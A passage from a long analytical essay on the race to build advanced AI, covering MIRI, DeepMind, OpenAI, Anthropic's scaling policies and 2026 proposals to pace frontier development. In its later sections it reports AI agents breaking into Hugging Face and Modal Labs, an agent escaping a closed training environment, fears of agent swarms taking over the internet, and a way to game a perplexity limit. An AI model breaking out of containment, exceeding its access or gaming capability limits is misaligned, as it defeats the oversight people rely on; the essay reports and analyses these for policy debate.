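His estimate of the danger also rose, from the 20 per cent in his 2001 example to near certainty by 2023, in large part because his own research had failed.

The leading builders had changed too. In 2000 he hoped to be first, and the argument for stopping was easy to reject because a slowdown threatened the project he trusted most. By 2023 the leaders were companies whose methods he considered hopeless. Two facts count against the cynical explanation that he came to support stopping because he had lost the race. MIRI gave up on its main research more than two years before the *TIME* article, and neither the article nor MIRI's strategy includes an exemption for careful nonprofits. His lost position may still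 have made the argument for stopping easier to accept.

### Wei Dai's criticism, and what a halt would be for

Wei Dai thought the original plan had always been wrong. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), he argued that if the team could not be sure of its design, it would have had to either not launch or be reckless. Success would have given a small group the power to alter or destroy the world. Most people would not have trusted MIRI with that power if they had known about the plan, so MIRI would have had to break widely accepted ethical rules. He also blamed the plan for drawing other companies into the race and making it harder for advocates of a pause to be heard.

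The ethical criticism doesn't depend on hindsight. Leitl raised much of it in 2002, and Yudkowsky could have accepted it then without knowing anything about GPUs or GPT-4.

One reader replied to Wei Dai that everyone already knew the plan was bad, so showing this was not enough and he had to compare it with an alternative. One possible alternative was that nobody on Earth ever builds a superintelligence, but as the reader understood Yudkowsky's present view, that was not feasible. A halt might gain an extra decade or two, and then people would need another plan.

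A decade or two is less than the thirty years or more that Yudkowsky allowed for the safety problem in *TIME*. MIRI does not want to stop forever, and says it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that smarter researchers could solve the problem in the shorter time. According to MIRI, both think that humanity should enhance human minds, for instance by uploading them, before it attempts alignment.

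This closely resembles Leitl's 2000 proposal to put uploading before AI. MIRI credits Soares with the suggestion that researchers should pursue uploading or enhancement instead of AI, and nothing suggests that Leitl persuaded anyone. But Yudkowsky knew the idea, because he had spent years arguing against it and questioning how uploading could come first.

A treaty that tracks chips is a partial answer to that question, since it would hold AI back in the meantime. But the treaty would lower the permitted amount of computing power over the years, while uploading would need a great deal of it. Inspectors would have to license huge computers for copying brains and make sure that nobody trained an AI on them. Improving people's intelligence biologically would avoid this problem, but in 2008 Yudkowsky feared that regulators would not approve the experiments and that the work would take too long.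 If a halt lasts only a decade or two, children born with enhanced intelligence at its start would barely have grown up by its end.

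## Did fear of a single team create more teams?

While MIRI was giving up on building its own AI, people who knew of its warnings were founding companies to build one. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and its founders met their main early investor through the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. OpenAI started in San Francisco in 2015, largely because its founders were afraid of DeepMind.

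### DeepMind's first investors

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, once worked at Ben Goertzel's company Webmind, according to the online biography *Shane Legg*. He later wrote a doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines, and met Demis Hassabis at University College London in 2009.

Legg wrote a blog post that year about how to fund safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can do). *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes his view that the Singularity Institute seemed to trust only one centrally coordinated project with a provably correct design. He called this "betting on one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that", and expected it to fail. He preferred a parent organisation that would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress, and work on general safety ideas in the background. Once a team got close to AGI, everyone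 would concentrate on making its design safe.

Legg objected to a single team because it would probably fail, not because it might become too powerful. His plan could work if the parent organisation paid for every serious team, because it could then tell the others to wait. Any team it didn't fund would have no reason to stop.

DeepMind found its largest early investor, Peter Thiel, through people who feared AI. Hassabis and Legg looked for money at the Singularity Summit, the Institute's annual conference. Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel, according to *Book Review*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind. Thiel put up £1.4 million of the company's first £2 million, according to *DeepMind and Google*. But Thiel himself had told the 2009 summit that he worried less about a robot uprising than about the Singularity taking too long.

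Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and another early investor, was much closer to the Institute's view. In a 2011 exchange that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited, Tallinn put the chance of people dying in an AI disaster at 10 per cent or more. He credited the Institute with bringing the problem to his attention, and hoped its research would make it more likely that somebody built a Friendly AI first. He also saw the danger as a reason to want more teams. He thought the world needed "many more safety-conscious research groups", commercial or not, and knew of only two to five.

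### What Google promised

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $600 million. According to *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with Mallaby, DeepMind's founders had insisted that Google not use their technology for weapons and that an independent committee oversee the use of any AGI. In an article republished by the Oxford Martin School, Tallinn told a journalist that as far as he knew, Google had not made the best financial offer. He had not taken part in the negotiations, but he thought DeepMind chose Google partly because it promised an ethics board.

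DeepMind refused to name the board's members, so outsiders could not tell whether the board did anything. DeepMind's executives spent years seeking more independence from Google. They failed in April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory to respond faster to ChatGPT.

The promise about weapons did not last either. A former employee writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Google signed a contract with the Pentagon that did not rule out autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Mallaby accepts that Hassabis has fallen short of this commitment. Hassabis himself told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI but failing as its steward.

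DeepMind's founders saw the danger that Hibbard had described in 2003 and bargained over it. They could bargain effectively only before the sale, because afterwards the company that had made the promises owned the laboratory.

### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

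This email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects exhibits from Musk's lawsuit and messages that OpenAI published in its defence. Both sides chose material that would help them win. But Altman and Musk wrote the 2015 messages long before they fell out, so the messages are fairly good evidence of what they wanted at the time.

Altman reasoned as Michael Roy Ames had on SL4 in 2002: somebody will build it, so it had better be us. A month later Altman proposed that five people govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They would use the technology "for the good of the world", and where it wasn't obvious what that meant, "the 5 of us would decide". Musk replied, "Agree on all". This first plan would have left the hard cases, probably including most of the important ones,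 to five rich men, whereas Yudkowsky had spent years trying to keep his own opinions out of his AI.

By the time OpenAI opened in December, its founders were talking about spreading the power of AI widely. Musk wrote in April 2016 that they had created OpenAI so that AI would not be "controlled by any one company or person". In February he had told Greg Brockman, another founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Musk was describing a rival, and he gave no evidence that Hassabis held that philosophy.

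Some of these ideas came from the older debate. A commenter on the archive recalls that Musk and Altman had both read Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and had met him by the end of 2015. In January 2016 a critic sent Musk a blog post warning that open publication could be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told his colleagues that the post argued that in a hard takeoff, if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with enough computers to build the unsafe kind. He agreed that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI, and said that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should share the benefits, to which Musk answered "Yup".

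In March, however, Brockman was preparing to tell *Wired* that many AIs of similar ability "could keep any one bad actor in check". His argument is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's, because if OpenAI stops sharing its methods as they become powerful, other people's AIs may not be strong enough to check the strongest one.

### How a counterweight becomes a competitor

From its first day, OpenAI had to bid against the companies it feared. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to his recruits. The next day, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000.

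Less than two years after OpenAI was created to prevent one company from getting too far ahead, it was seeking a large lead itself. Its founders had realised that they needed far more computers. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had about 100,000, roughly 170 times as many as OpenAI. He also wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to a new chip.

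Only a business could raise that much money, so the founders started negotiating over who would run one. Musk proposed to appoint four of the first seven directors and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control". He expected the board to grow to about sixteen members, which would reduce his share of the seats to a quarter. According to an adviser's notes, Brockman and Sutskever's one non-negotiable condition was that no single person could ever have absolute control of AGI.

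On 20 September 2017 they told Musk that his plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. They wrote that they shared his fear that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship, so it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. They also asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive and whether AGI was really his main motivation, and admitted that the prospect of making money had kept them from raising these concerns sooner. Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough.

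OpenAI (2024) cites this dispute as the reason it rejected Musk's terms. The company has an obvious interest in that version, but the email supports it, and Brockman and Sutskever risked losing their main donor. Denying Musk control also left more of it to them and Altman, though.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, after warning that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google. Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to run AI at Tesla, told him that a laboratory that published its research but lacked the money to compete might be making things worse, because Google could copy any advance almost immediately and use it on a larger scale. So people close to OpenAI could already see that an extra team might strengthen the company it was supposed to balance. OpenAI chose to grow, and in 2019 created a company in which the first investors could earn up to 100 times their money.

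### The trial

Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, later sued it, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that he asked the court to direct $150 billion to a charitable trust and to unwind the for-profit company. After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted that finding on 18 May 2026 and dismissed his claims. She also dismissed his claim against Microsoft, an early investor in OpenAI.

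The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* pointed out that the jury decided only that Musk sued too late. The verdict therefore leaves open whether OpenAI's leaders broke their original promise. Musk, who had feared that one person would control AI, had by then become a competitor. He started his own AI company, xAI, in 2023, and it has since merged with his rocket company, SpaceX.

The trial also revisited November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman as chief executive. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he returned five days later, after employees protested. In 2017 Musk had told Brockman and Sutskever that their ability to leave was their greatest power, and they had disagreed. The threat of a mass departure proved very powerful in 2023, but it protected Altman from the board that was supposed to control him.

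### A promise to stop competing

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

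In principle this is a good answer to the race, because a team ready to help the winner has much less reason to cut corners. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was close enough to winning, and the founders had already shown how little they trusted one another on such questions.

The trigger also works worst in a close race. Suppose three companies are evenly matched and at least one of them is certain to build AGI within two years. If success means building it first, each company has a one-in-three chance, so none meets the condition. If success means building it at all, several companies could meet the condition together, but OpenAI could reasonably say that none of them was ahead of it.

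There is no public record of OpenAI applying the clause. The closest case came after the board fired Altman, when OpenAI discussed a merger with Anthropic that might have put Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge. Drew reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Sutskever testified Anthropic was at first excited by the idea. He blamed practical obstacles for the failure of the talks, according to the Marketing AI Institute, and named Helen Toner, then a board member, as the person who had suggested a merger. Toner publicly disputed his account. The board was trying to resolve a leadership crisis rather than standing aside for a rival close to AGI.

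In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that omit the promise. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) instead expected that OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, Desmarais (2026) took this to mean that the company would no longer step aside.

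That may be how OpenAI's leaders now think, but they have not formally withdrawn the promise. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed that its new company would publish the Charter. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes the Charter as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. Neither side can end the agreement alone. But the duty to publish the promise is much easier to enforce than the promise itself, especially because the promise's conditions are so loose.

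### Anthropic and the careful builder

Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left senior jobs at OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues the next year. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei denied that they left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because they opposed selling products. He said they had their own view of how to develop AI carefully and honestly, and that it was more productive to try it with people they trusted than to keep arguing with somebody else's vision.

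Anthropic's general argument is that powerful AI is coming whatever the company does, so careful developers should be among the leaders. It also argues that some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so people need those models to study them. OpenAI had already written in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge because advocacy alone would not be enough.

There is a documented link to the Singularity Institute, though Amodei rejected much of the Institute's argument. In a 2011 phone call with Karnofsky and Amodei, Tallinn compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or a very different one, and that the actions people associated with defusing it might be the most likely to set it off. He also found the idea of Friendly AI too vague to rely on. Tallinn, who had been persuaded by the Institute's argument, led Anthropic's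 first big investment round ten years later.

In 2000, the Institute's case for building AI was much like Anthropic's, but Yudkowsky expected one launch to settle everything, so coming second would have been worthless. Anthropic can do some good without winning by publishing safety research, showing competitors that customers will pay for a safer product, and giving governments evidence for stricter rules. Outsiders can partly check whether this works by watching what competitors copy.

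The disadvantage is that Anthropic constantly has to keep up with its rivals. In 2000, the Institute had no customers or shareholders and could have stopped at any time. Anthropic funds each new model by selling the previous one, and those sales also push its rivals to move faster.

Whether a more careful newcomer reduces the overall risk depends partly on how its competitors respond, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the existing companies carry a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a newcomer with a 10 per cent risk has one chance in four of finishing first. If nothing else changes, the overall risk falls to 25 per cent. If the others also copy the newcomer's precautions and their own risk drops to 20 per cent, the overall risk is 17.5 per cent. But if the extra competition pushes the others' risk above about 37 per cent, the newcomer has increased the overall risk. People inside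 the company can observe its own carefulness most easily, and probably have the most trouble observing its effect on competitors.

The newcomer may also be wrong about being more careful. OpenAI's founders believed they would be more careful than DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders later believed the same about themselves and OpenAI. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started another company, Safe Superintelligence. An outsider who accepts the argument each time a new company makes it will end up supporting a race among many companies.

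### Would the race have happened anyway?

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. He credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was probably teasing Yudkowsky, who by then wanted companies like OpenAI shut down. But the story of the introduction to Thiel supports the claim about DeepMind, and Altman's email of May 2015 shows that fear of a single winner was a motive for starting OpenAI.

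The other explanation is that AI had become useful. Neural networks started to beat other methods at recognising images in 2012, and companies wanted them for search, translation and advertising. Other companies were already spending heavily on researchers when OpenAI was starting out. Brockman, one of its founders, reported in early 2016 that Facebook had verbally offered one researcher about $1.25 million a year and was paying another $800,000. Google researchers, not OpenAI's, invented the transformer in 2017. Karpathy thought the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s and that progress came mainly from computing power, data and engineering. If he was right, any company with enough money could have made the same progress.

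Advanced AI would therefore very likely exist even without the warnings, but they probably affected who built it and how soon the public race began. OpenAI released ChatGPT while Google was holding back because it thought the public would not tolerate a chatbot that made things up. Hassabis admitted to Mallaby that people were far more tolerant than Google had assumed, according to TBPN Digest. Without a serious rival, Google could have waited longer.

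The case also differs by company. Fear of one dominant team is well documented at OpenAI. It had little to do with DeepMind, whose founders wanted to build AGI and found investors who had already thought about it. Anthropic's founders were driven more by distrust of how OpenAI's leaders were doing the work than by any theory about a single winner.

Google's internal plans from 2021 and 2022 would help separate the two explanations. If Google meant to release a chatbot soon anyway, OpenAI brought the race forward by months rather than years. Another test is when laboratories without personal ties to this debate, such as those in China, began spending heavily on large language models. Commercial forces explain more if they were already doing so before ChatGPT, while OpenAI's example, and indirectly the fear that created OpenAI, explains more if most of them began afterwards.

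It would also help to know what OpenAI's first researchers would otherwise have done. Several came from Google or had offers from it. If they would otherwise have worked at Google, then talent was really concentrating there, and the fear of one dominant company dispersed it. The founders' public statements are weaker evidence, since Musk wrote that the whole point of OpenAI's announcement was to attract talented people.

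### One project or several?

Some people now want to merge the competing teams. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Brockman had foreseen something similar in July 2017, when he listed OpenAI's future stages for Musk as a nonprofit, then a business, then "Government project (when: ??)". Hassabis hoped for an international project like CERN, the physics laboratory that many countries run. The Wire's *No, the people who are building AI don't know* counts his idea among the failed attempts to govern AI that Mallaby describes.

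The best reason to merge is that a joint project could slow down for longer without losing its lead. Suppose the second American company is three weeks behind the first, and the best Chinese developer is six months behind. The leader can spend at most three weeks on extra safety tests before the second company overtakes it, but a merged American project could spend up to six months. A project that included China could take longer still.

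One project may also be easier to guard. If five companies each have a 10 per cent chance every year of losing their best model to spies, the chance that at least one model is stolen in a year is 41 per cent. A joint project would attract all the spies, but even if its risk were twice that of a single company, a theft would still be about half as likely as with five companies. The joint project compares less well if its model is much more powerful than any of the five would have been.

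The case for several projects starts with Legg's point about betting on one horse. If everyone works on one design and it has a hidden flaw, there is no alternative. Separate companies can also test each other's models and hire each other's dissenters. The Amodeis could leave OpenAI and continue their work elsewhere, whereas a researcher in a single world project who thought the managers were reckless could only resign.

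The more serious objection is that merging the Western projects would concentrate power. The research nonprofit Forethought tentatively argued against a merger in 2024, mainly for this reason. A national project would put the strongest AI in the hands of one government, and might provoke the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described. An international project would share control more fairly, but the United States and China would have to trust each other with their most valuable technology.

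Altman proposes another way to avoid concentration, which is to give as many people as possible access to AI. He writes that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralised way. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that he omits a third possibility, a varied field of competing providers. The omission matters because a company that gives a billion people access to its AI can still change the model, raise the price or close their accounts. Users have much more power if they can switch to a competitor.

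The history of DeepMind and OpenAI gives a practical reason to be wary of merging teams. Both began with safeguards that their founders seem to have meant, and those safeguards weakened as the work became valuable. A joint project would be more valuable than either, and nobody outside it could compete with it if its safeguards failed. Before it pulled ahead, its members would need to give outside inspectors real power to stop the work.

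Having several teams is good protection only while they remain similarly advanced. A company far ahead of the others would have very little reason to join a common project on equal terms.

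## Can one company hold back on its own?

A company that stops alone removes only the danger from its own AI, and it may lose customers, researchers and influence to a rival that keeps going. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its title from the standard model of this problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would be better off if they both cooperated, but each does better by refusing, whatever the other does.

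The table illustrates this for two AI companies. The payoffs are invented, higher is better, and A's comes first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each company gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, so both prefer joint restraint. But if B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. B faces the same choice, so both race.

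The problem is milder if a company racing alone would probably cause a disaster that killed everyone, including its own staff. Suppose this lowers the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 2. Each company would then hold back if it thought the other was more likely than not to do the same. Distrust could still start a race, even though neither would gain by racing while the other held back.

Each company could promise to hold back for as long as the other does. Such a promise works well when combined with inspections, but neither achieves much alone, because companies can cheat in secret without inspections, and inspections achieve little if nobody acts on the findings. Suppose inspectors detect half of all cheating early enough for the other company to resume work and catch up. A company that cheats then gets a payoff of 1 if it is caught and 4 if it isn't, for an average of 2.5, which is worse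 than the 3 it would get by keeping its promise. With these payoffs, inspectors need to detect only a little over a third of cheating to make it worse on average than keeping the promise.

Promises and inspections can sustain joint restraint but may not start it, because a company that expects its rival to cheat from the first day will still race. A government could start it by penalizing any company that races. If half of those that race receive a penalty worth 4, the average penalty for racing is 2, and each company does better by holding back even if it doesn't trust the other at all.

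| Arrangement | A's payoff if B holds back | A's payoff if B races |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 by holding back, 4 by racing | 0 by holding back, 1 by racing |
| Mutual promises, with half of cheating caught early | 3 by holding back, 2.5 by racing | 0.5 by holding back, 1 by racing |
| A penalty of 4 for half of those who race | 3 by holding back, 2 by racing | 0 by holding back, −1 by racing |

These numbers apply only if both companies fear a race. A company that is confident in its own AI may prefer a race to a joint stop, and then only the penalty would change its mind. A voluntary agreement is therefore vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic company can determine how fast they all move.

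### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections that would keep the risk acceptable at each level, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It implicitly required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its protections (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic would test its own models and decide for itself whether it had reached that point.

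The promise always had exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic said it could loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it added a much broader exception. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own protections, because it would be adding little to the total risk. It said that in that case it would admit the danger publicly and press the American government to regulate.

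Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* quotes the policy's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, this "could result in a world that is less safe". Under the new policy, Anthropic's leaders would delay development only if they thought the company was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

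Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces the pause with regular risk reports, some with outside reviewers, and a public plan for safety work. It also separates the company's commitments from its recommendations for the industry.

Many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. He thought the claim that competition had made Anthropic retreat was oversimplified but not wrong.

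Anthropic's reasoning holds up if the company is more careful than its rivals and a pause would not influence them. In the first table, pausing would then give it a payoff of 0 and achieve nothing. But every company that believes it is the careful one can reason the same way, and then none of them stops. Anthropic could have addressed its worry about competition by promising to pause if named rivals did too. Instead, it promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, a promise that equally careless companies could all keep without changing anything.

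OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already included similar exceptions in their safety frameworks. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and determine that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

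These companies have been fairly open about the problem, but each says it may loosen its safeguards if a rival does, and none promises to stop if its rivals stop. One careless company could therefore lower the standard for all the others, and no company has a comparable way to raise it by being careful. OpenAI's conditions for loosening its safeguards would at least make the decline slower and more visible.

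### Weeks, but not years

Companies have nevertheless paused on their own. Axios reported that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs, Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training its models. In September 2026, OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a closed training environment. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company later said this pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

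Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026) in the investor newsletter *AI*. It now also waits 14 days after training each leading model before using it to improve later ones. Its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading when it announced this. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors showed no sign of punishing a short delay.

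A company can hold back alone for some weeks, particularly after a frightening incident, when its staff and the public expect it to. But if it paused for a year while rivals were only months behind, they could overtake it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic, at second hand, as saying that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. That is a good argument against relying on lone pauses, though a short one can still give a company time to fix a fault it has just found.

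### From a six-month pause to "pacing"

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and it called on governments to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly. But it proposed no test for identifying these systems and named no inspectors.

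More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, but no leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, founded xAI the same year. The nearest thing to a joint promise came in May 2024, when sixteen companies told governments at a summit in Seoul that they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company could choose its own thresholds, so the promise did little to prevent lenient ones.

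Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about laboratory research, but governments could have used the time to build an inspection system, which would have been very useful by 2026.

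On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories, including Amodei and staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who ran Safe Superintelligence.

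The letter's signatories wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI backed the letter and said the world would need to slow AI development at some point if it accelerated too much.

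Asking for tools first made it easier for people with different views to sign, but it left open how much they wanted to slow down. Dean Ball, a signatory, wrote that most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace "still much faster than even today's rate" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*). As a hypothetical example, if AI were about to progress ten times as fast as today, limiting it to three times today's pace would count as a slowdown, though most people would probably call it an acceleration.

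### Amodei's waiting period

In September, Amodei asked for a slowdown. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly that summer, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatically devoted group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet.

Amodei proposed three steps, each needing wider agreement than the last. First, each company would give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, which some bank supervisors already have. Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government help because some forms of cooperation between competitors may be illegal. Last, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian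 ones, as far as they could check compliance. Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well.

In November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require evaluators inside companies, risk assessments, testing and audits, set a speed limit on AI improving AI, and create powers to slow the leading developers. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

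Anthropic's own 14-day wait is a trial version of this rule, and Amodei said the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found the offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Anthropic's models would follow once self-improvement took off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months.

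So only the proposed law would come near the year or two that Amodei said he wanted. Even those totals are too high, because a company can keep improving AI with its older models during each wait.

The rule would also be hard to enforce without people inside the company. A company could claim that a new model did not advance the frontier, or describe work on its next model as safety research. Evaluators who could see what the staff used the model for might notice, but competitors would have to trust the evaluators, because much of the best evidence stays confidential, as it did in METR's redacted report on Anthropic.

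### A limit based on predicting text

OpenAI prefers to measure the models themselves. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

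Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which Pachocki had put forward the week before. As a language model reads a text, it gives a probability to each word (strictly, each piece of a word) that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln p over the whole text, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right word a one in ten chance has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in eight, its perplexity falls to 8.

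One advantage of perplexity is that it keeps falling as models improve, whereas models soon get nearly every question right on many other tests. It also reflects better algorithms, which a limit on computing power misses. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thought this made it much better than computing power alone.

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures although they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan responded on 4 December with Anthropic's figures and an offer to work together on shared measures. In this small case, one company's openness led another to follow, though the same information could also encourage a race.

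Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, nevertheless saw drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. Developers measure perplexity after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for solving problems and completing tasks. Perplexity doesn't reflect the gains from this second stage, so a limit would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which brings its own safety problems.

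A limit on perplexity alone would not have distinguished between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the two models had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale that combines many tests. The best score on that scale had been rising by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so the gap amounts to about a year and a half of progress.

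Kaplan also thought developers could easily cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a highly capable model that never uses the letter z. Suppose one word in 250 contains a z, and the developer trains the model to give each of those words a probability of one in ten billion instead of one in ten. The model's perplexity rises by about 9 per cent, which could keep it above a permitted minimum even though the model is practically as capable as before.

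An inspector with access to the model could spot such a crude trick by looking at where the model made its errors, but subtler tricks would be harder to find. Pachocki acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between companies, that they don't show which dangerous things a model can do, and that nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Larsen and colleagues concluded that a limit on perplexity would be good, though other proposals were better, and that it could be part of a larger system. That seems right, because a company would find it much harder to cheat on perplexity, tests of the finished model and a record of its reinforcement learning all at once.

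The main gaps in OpenAI's plan are where the first limit should be, who would check it, and what would happen to a company that crossed it. Constantin noted that Altman and Brockman specified none of these. They said only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

| Proposal | Who must agree | What people would measure | What triggers a stop | How others would notice cheating |
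|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | All leading laboratories, or governments | Power compared with GPT-4, by no stated test | Nothing further; the pause starts at once | Verification demanded, method left open |
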